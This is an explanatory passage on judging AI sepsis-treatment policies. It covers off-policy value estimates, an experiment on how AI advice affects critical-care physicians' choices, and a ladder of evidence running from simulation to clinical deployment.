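Few studies test both a policy's estimated value and its effect on clinicians' decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system learned from the records of 21,065 patients with probable sepsis. Every four hours, it finds the 100 most similar situations in those records, estimates the death rate under each of twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimated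 rate.

The researchers used weighted importance sampling to compare the system with the doctors who had treated 6,928 other patients. They based the comparison on a value that combines survival with changes in organ-failure score. They then repeated it in four groups of patients, each defined by a different measure of difficulty.

| Patients | AI policy minus clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
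| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| High organ-failure score | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The AI policy scored above the clinicians overall but below them in three of the four groups. The intervals for the differences in those groups include zero, so the study doesn't show that the policy was worse than clinicians in complex cases. There is clearer evidence that its score relative to clinicians was lower than in other patients, by 4.83 points where plausible treatments differed widely and by 6.00 where many organ systems were abnormal. Severe illness alone didn't cause the drop. The policy seems to have done worse when the right treatment was unclear, which is when a clinician is most likely to want advice.

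The overall result deserves some trust because the policy stayed fairly close to practice, matching doctors' fluid decisions 67.6% of the time and their vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time. But the result comes from the same estimator that made random treatment look better than intensive-care doctors in the evaluation by Luo and colleagues.

For the second part, 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for up to six complex cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists had rated all the options in advance, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

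| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They scored about 9 points higher than unaided physicians, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077), so the evidence that the advice improved on ordinary care is suggestive at best.

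Physicians often modified poor advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. They tended to choose a plan close to the recommended one, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor decision, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Some said that a surprising recommendation made them look at the case again. But poor advice still influenced them. Physicians chose the exact recommended plan 26.8% of the time with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

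A simulator that lets the AI policy treat patients alone corresponds to the last column of the table, where the recommended treatments were optimal 31.8% of the time and looked clearly worse than those chosen by unaided doctors. But physicians who used those recommendations did at least as well as unaided ones. A policy that wins in simulation could also lead to worse decisions if its advice is confusing or if doctors change it for the worse.

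A simulator can include some of this behaviour. Kwon and colleagues' diabetes simulator models whether the patient accepts each recommendation. A similar model of doctors would need data on how they alter advice, and the sepsis experiment suggests that the format of the advice matters as much as its quality. That experiment differs from real care because it used written cases and expert ratings instead of patients' outcomes, and most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals.

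### Where simulation stands on the ladder of evidence

Zhao proposes a six-rung ladder of evidence for a treatment policy. Each rung depends on the ones below it and doesn't replace them. The last column of the table shows how the ladder applies to simulation.

| Rung | Question | What simulation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical one? | It can expose a reward that a policy exploits |
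| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Nothing, if the simulator comes from the same records |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | It can test estimators against known answers, as in EpiCare |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | It can vary patients, parameters and resources freely |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | It is an early step before tests in a hospital |
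| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Very little |

Within the fifth rung, Zhao suggests moving from replayed records and simulation to tests at other sites, then to silent deployment, in which the system runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. The last steps are limited use by clinicians and a controlled trial. Even after a perfect simulation result, most of these steps remain.

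Zhao also says that a study should check its simulator's predicted changes and outcomes along the paths the new policy would take, not only on average, and report the results. For the sepsis policy, this would mean checking predictions for patients whose doctors acted as the policy recommends. A simulator that is accurate for usual care can still be wrong for unusual care, and the further a policy departs from what doctors do, the more of it remains untested. The study should also report results for important groups of patients, the conditions under which the policy stops being acceptable, and any policies the developers rejected.

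Finally, a study should name the highest stage it has reached. Zhao's stages are, in order, retrospective analysis, testing at other sites, silent deployment, assisted use, randomised evaluation and monitored operation. Simulation isn't one of them, and Zhao hopes that clear labels will stop readers from mistaking a simulated result for clinical validation. Closed-loop insulin algorithms have gone furthest, reaching trials in patients. The sepsis system has a retrospective analysis and an experiment on written cases.

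The evidence a policy needs also depends on how much it can do without supervision. Zhao argues that policies should need stronger evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are. A controller that changes an insulin pump's dose every few minutes may cause harm before anyone notices, whereas a doctor can reject a dose that a policy only suggests. If both policies beat a protocol by the same margin in the same simulator, that result might justify trying the second with doctors who review each dose, but only a silent test of the controller.
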